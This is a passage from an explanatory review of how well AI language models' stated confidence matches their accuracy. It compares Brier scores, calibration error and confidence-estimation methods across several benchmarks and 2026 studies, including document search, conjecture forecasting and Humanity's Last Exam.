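Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 tie for the best Brier score among the models. Gemini answered more questions correctly, but Claude gained more from varying its confidence. Its score improved by 0.079 over reporting the same confidence for every question, compared with 0.040 for Gemini. The volunteer gained the most, scoring 0.105 against 0.208 for constant confidence. However, this was one person with internet access and one minute per question, so the result is weak evidence about people in general.

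Two hundred questions are enough to distinguish a Brier score of 0.103 from one of 0.367, but too few to rank the leading models. Each answer's Brier loss lies between 0 and 1, so an average of 0.103 has a standard error of at most about 0.02. The published margins, such as ±0.006 for Claude Opus 4.6, are smaller because they cover only the variation between three runs on the same questions and leave out the variation from the choice of questions. The lowest ECEs are also close to the small-sample floor, which is 0.071 for 200 questions spread evenly over ten bins.

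The scoring of refusals affects some models more than others. When a response contained no usable answer, the researchers assigned it a random answer and a confidence of 25 percent. GPT-5 Nano, a small model, gave no usable answer 18.7 percent of the time. Most refusals came on the book questions, where models declined to reproduce copyrighted text, so these models' scores partly reflect copyright policy.

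On the unknowable questions, the stronger models usually gave their answers 25 percent confidence but were right more often than that. Perhaps some options were easier to rule out than the question writer intended. ffrench-Constant and colleagues consider this underconfidence better than overconfidence in most applications.

### Confidence after searching through documents

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested newer models on work closer to that of a financial analyst. Six models answered 41 questions about a synthetic collection of filings, memos and meeting minutes, using tools to search and read the files. Each question required combining two to five facts. The models had access to only the documents needed for the answer in one condition and to the whole collection in the other. Every model answered each question three times in each condition and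 gave a confidence from 0 to 100.

When given only the documents it needed, GPT-5.6 Sol reported a confidence of at least 90 percent in all 123 answers. Its confidence averaged 98.5 percent, but only 82.9 percent of the answers were correct. It made 21 errors, but would have made about two if its confidence had been accurate. The standard error of the accuracy would be 3.4 percentage points if the answers were independent. If the three answers to each question were always all right or all wrong, there would effectively be 41 observations, and the standard error would be 5.9 points. The 15.6-point gap between confidence and accuracy is more than twice the larger standard error.

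Some of those 21 errors may be grading mistakes. The grader compared text, so it sometimes rejected a correct answer because a date or an amount was in an unexpected format. Across all models and conditions, a more tolerant matching program changed 46 of about 1,470 grades from wrong to right. Sánchez also found two of the 41 questions defective. But grading mistakes alone could explain GPT-5.6 Sol's gap only if about 19 of its 21 wrong answers were actually right.

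Anthropic's Fable 5 used more of the confidence scale. In the same condition, it gave 97 answers a confidence of 90 percent or more. Its average confidence in those answers was 94.5 percent, and 94.8 percent of them were correct. Of the 20 answers it gave a confidence in the eighties, 65 percent were correct. Fable 5's confidence could therefore help a user decide which answers to check, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol put every answer in the same narrow range.

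Sánchez also gave five of the six models an easier test, reading values from images of charts and tables. The table compares average confidence with accuracy, both in percent. The averages for the document tests combine the figures he reports for four ranges of confidence and leave out answers without a number.

| Model | Charts: confidence / accuracy | Needed documents only | Whole collection |
|---|---|---|---|
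| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98 / 97 | 99 / 83 | 98 / 79 |
| Fable 5 | 89 / 97 | 92 / 89 | 88 / 81 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 90 / 96 | 92 / 87 | 85 / 74 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98 / 84 | 100 / 85 | 94 / 73 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 94 / 95 | 96 / 83 | 95 / 74 |

GPT-5.6 Sol looks almost perfectly calibrated on the charts, but across the table its accuracy falls by 18 points while its average confidence barely changes. Fable 5 is underconfident on the charts and overconfident when it has to search the whole collection. A single test would have misrepresented either model's calibration.

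An ECE computed from the four ranges rises from 0.16 to 0.19 for GPT-5.6 Sol when the whole collection is present, and from 0.05 to 0.10 for Fable 5. The 0.05 is weak evidence of miscalibration, because a perfectly calibrated model with the same confidences would average about 0.035 on 123 independent answers, and more when the 123 are three answers to each of 41 questions.

The preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the two best models on ConfidenceBench. In Sánchez's study, Gemini 3.1 Pro stated an average confidence of 99.9 percent when given only the documents it needed, but 85 percent of its answers were right. The studies used different tasks and prompts. ConfidenceBench explained what several points on the confidence scale meant and included questions where any answer would obviously be a guess, while Sánchez asked only for a number from 0 to 100. We can't tell from these two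 studies whether the tasks or the prompts mattered more.

Across all six models, 72 percent of the wrong answers in the collection had a confidence of 80 or more. This figure falls to about half under a provisional regrading. It is also a poor measure of miscalibration, because a model that gives high confidence to nearly every answer will also give it to most of its errors, even if it makes very few.

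### Too cautious on easy questions, too sure on hard ones

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) studied this dependence on difficulty in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. They registered their analysis plan in advance and tested 11 older models, including GPT-4o, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on six sets of questions. Overall, average confidence was 88 percent and average accuracy was 79 percent.

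That 9-point gap depends on the mix of questions. Here are results for two of the models on four of the sets.

| Questions | o3: confidence / accuracy | o3: ECE | GPT-4o: confidence / accuracy | GPT-4o: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false trivia | 83 / 86 | 0.04 | 93 / 85 | 0.08 |
| School science | 83 / 98 | 0.15 | 92 / 97 | 0.05 |
| SAT reading passages | 76 / 98 | 0.22 | 79 / 93 | 0.15 |
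| Law-school logic puzzles | 82 / 97 | 0.15 | 86 / 36 | 0.50 |

o3 solved nearly all the logic puzzles and was underconfident about them. GPT-4o solved about a third of them with a slightly higher average confidence. On the school science questions GPT-4o had the lower ECE, although o3 was slightly more accurate, because o3's confidence was too low. A test made up only of SAT and science questions would have found both models underconfident.

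Psychologists have long observed the same pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect. It appears whenever confidence changes less than accuracy does. A model that states 85 percent for everything is overconfident on a test where it gets 60 percent right and underconfident on one where it gets 97 percent right. Michael and colleagues offer a similar explanation for people and models, that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy and so rises and falls less than accuracy does.

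The LifeEval test varies difficulty without changing the subject. Each question gives the model a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Because American actuarial tables give the actual probability for any guess, the test avoids the sampling error that comes from grading answers as right or wrong. For the 1-year range, the models stated 34.2 percent on average, and the actual probability was 9.6 percent. For the 20-year range, they stated 80.5 percent, and the actual probability was 92.0 percent.

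In another of the six sets, models judged a supplied answer to a question about a short passage. The prompt described the answer as the model's own, and about half were deliberately false. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 96 percent confidence in the answers, with an ECE of 0.45, while o3 averaged 54 percent, with an ECE of 0.02. Claude Sonnet 4 was well calibrated on LifeEval, with an ECE of 0.06, so its overconfidence here may have much to do with being told that the answer was its own.

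### Predicting success on unsolved problems

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked for forecasts on much harder problems. On August 12, 2026, they had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open mathematical conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50 percent chance of settling in one or two focused sessions. It gave each a probability of success between 0.50 and 0.99. The same model family then worked on all of them until September 1, using literature searches, computation and parallel copies.

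An audit removed eight problems that had already been solved before the forecasts and five that were badly formulated. The model settled 9 of the remaining 87, or 10.3 percent. Its stated probabilities averaged 61.7 percent, which corresponds to about 54 successes. The researchers checked the nine results with Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs, although some of the proofs assume certain geometric facts.

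| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 0.048 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 0.053 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 0.176 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 0.375 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0 |

The ECE is 0.513 and the Brier score is 0.351. These five bands give a reliability of about 0.267, a resolution of 0.010 and an uncertainty of 0.093. Reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty is 0.350, so nearly all of the avoidable loss is miscalibration. A forecast of 10.3 percent for every problem would have had a Brier score of 0.093, though nobody could have known in advance to choose 10.3 percent.

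The researchers selected problems by the model's stated confidence, which makes the ECE hard to interpret. If a model's ratings are noisy, the highest ones will include many overestimates, while the underestimates will be left off the list. Selection would not make a calibrated model look overconfident, because it would still solve 60 percent of the problems it rated at 0.6. The request also required 100 problems with ratings of at least 0.5. A model that had only 20 good candidates could not list only those without disobeying the prompt, and 42 of the 87 ratings lie just above the minimum. With 10.3 percent solved, even a rating of exactly 0.5 on every problem would have produced an ECE of 0.397. The study therefore gives good evidence that the model cannot pick out 100 conjectures it has an even chance of solving, but it does not show how the model would rate a random sample.

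The forecasts contained some information about which problems would be solved. Their AUROC is 0.714, and the 17 problems rated at 0.75 or more include four of the nine successes. Khaitan and colleagues conclude that the ratings can help mathematicians decide which problems to try first. The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than the evidence for overconfidence. With nine successes, the AUROC has a standard error of about 0.10 even if the problems are independent. They are not independent, because one argument settled two related problems and another settled three.

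### Humanity's Last Exam and the choice of formula

Models taking Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), the benchmark of very hard questions mentioned earlier, give a confidence with each answer. The paper that introduced it in early 2025 reported calibration errors above 80 percent for most of the models tested. These figures use the root-mean-square (RMS) variant of ECE, which Roelofs and colleagues also used. RMS error exceeds ordinary ECE by more when the gaps between confidence and accuracy are more uneven. For Qwen3.8-Max searching the whole collection in Sánchez's audit, the same four ranges give an ECE of 0.111 and an RMS error of 0.178. For the conjectures, where the gaps are all large, the two are 0.513 and 0.517. An RMS figure in a benchmark table or a developer's system card therefore can't be compared directly with an ordinary ECE from another source.

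HLE also includes only questions that several leading models failed to answer correctly, which can make even a calibrated model look overconfident. In the running example, the honest reporter is wrong on average on 5 of the questions it gives 0.9 and on 25 of those it gives 0.5. If someone builds a new test from those 30 questions and the reporter repeats its answers, its average confidence will be 0.57 and its accuracy zero, even though its true ECE on the original questions is zero. The effect should be smaller for newer models, which weren't used in the filtering, but it may not disappear because models tend to share some errors. HLE shows how a model behaves on questions of this kind, but it is a poor guide to the model's calibration on ordinary ones.

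### Which source of confidence works best

Xia and colleagues compared ten ways to get a confidence score on 11 models, including GPT-4o and open models with 7 to 123 billion parameters. The questions had short factual answers. The table shows averages over the models for six of the methods on two question sets, SciQ (school science) and PopQA (many questions about obscure people and things).

| Source of confidence | SciQ: ECE | SciQ: AUROC | PopQA: ECE | PopQA: AUROC |
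|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.84 |
| P(True) | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Classifier on internal state after the question | 0.06 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.82 |
| Classifier on internal state after the answer | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.88 |
| Score from attention patterns | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.61 |

Verbalized confidence did badly on the obscure questions by both measures. The models knew few of the answers but still stated high confidence, while their token probabilities separated right from wrong answers much better. The two classifiers had an advantage because Xia and colleagues trained them on graded answers to 2,000 questions from each question set. The attention score resembles the constant reporter because it has the lowest ECE in the table but an AUROC close to chance.

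Michael and colleagues, by contrast, found that verbalized confidence had a slightly lower ECE than token probabilities in most cases for GPT-4o and two Llama models. The token probabilities tended to be higher. In their study, the models wrote out their reasoning before choosing an option. Once a model has written that the answer must be C, the next "C" is almost certain, whatever the quality of the reasoning, so its token probability mostly measures whether the model will repeat itself. Xia's prompts asked for the answer alone, so the token probabilities still reflected the model's uncertainty between answers.

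When token probabilities are available, they are a reasonable source of confidence estimates for short answers without visible reasoning. For models that reason first, developers have to ask the model for its confidence or train a separate estimator. Neither study shows how agreement between samples would compare with these methods, because Michael and colleagues did not test it and Xia's method of measuring stability already uses repeated samples.

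### What changes when the prompt changes

Xia and colleagues also tested ten wordings of the same instruction, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". For each question, they compared the confidences of answers with the same meaning. The standard deviation of verbalized confidence was only 0.01 on SciQ and 0.02 on PopQA. It was higher for the probability of the answer's tokens, at about 0.06 and 0.05, and highest for the classifier that reads the internal state after the answer, at 0.11 and 0.08.

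This stability is not impressive by itself, because a model that always stated 0.7 would have a standard deviation of zero. Xia and colleagues also sampled answers to the same question from a single prompt and compared the confidences the model gave to answers with different meanings. They used a scale on which a model that always states the same confidence scores 0. In their simulation, an estimator that always gave 1 to right answers and 0 to wrong ones scored 1. Verbalized confidence scored 0.03 on SciQ and 0.07 on PopQA. A model that answers Paris in one sample and Lyon in another may therefore state nearly the same confidence in both, although at most one can be right.

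The rewordings were also mild and didn't change the meaning of the confidence scale. ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite a 2024 benchmark by Yang, Tsai and Yamada in which prompt design substantially affected the calibration of verbalized confidence. The two findings are compatible, since replacing one polite instruction with another may change little, while explaining the scale, giving an example number or asking for a probability for every option may change a lot. Michael's prompts, for instance, asked for probabilities for all the options that add up to 1, which forces a model to consider the alternatives.

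Models also tend to give confidences in round numbers. On LifeEval, 91.4 percent of the confidences from models without extended reasoning were multiples of 5 percent, compared with 61.1 percent of those from reasoning models and fewer than 1 percent of token probabilities.

### Model size, reasoning and later training

On ConfidenceBench, the larger model of a family had the better Brier score within each generation. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.103 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.145. Part of this gap comes from accuracy, which the Brier score rewards along with calibration. Newer versions often improved too, and Claude Opus went from 0.191 in version 4.1 to 0.149 in 4.5 and 0.103 in 4.6. However, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's most recent models, did worst. Xia and colleagues pooled many confidence methods and found weaker gains from size than earlier studies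 had, perhaps because the earlier studies looked mainly at token probabilities or verbalized confidence.

Reasoning before answering seems to help. On ConfidenceBench, GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.141 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high effort, so the highest setting brought no further gain. On LifeEval, the five reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the other six. But some of the reasoning models seem to have memorized the actuarial tables. An automated judge found strong signs of this in about 71 percent of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed almost no signs of it and still had an ECE of 0.04, so memorization can't explain the whole difference.

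Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2026) examined whether the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant harms calibration, a question raised by the GPT-4 report. In *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty*, they compared pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of small open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, using measures based on token probabilities. Instruction tuning made calibration significantly worse on many of the measures for multiple-choice general-knowledge questions, but some measures improved when the models had to produce the answer themselves.

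Moore and colleagues also report that the models tended to be better calibrated than people on these questions, but the two sets of numbers are not comparable. For the models, they computed ECE over bins, within which errors in opposite directions can cancel. For people, they averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy on each question. The people had not been asked how sure they were, so Moore and colleagues inferred their confidence from response times or from how much respondents disagreed.
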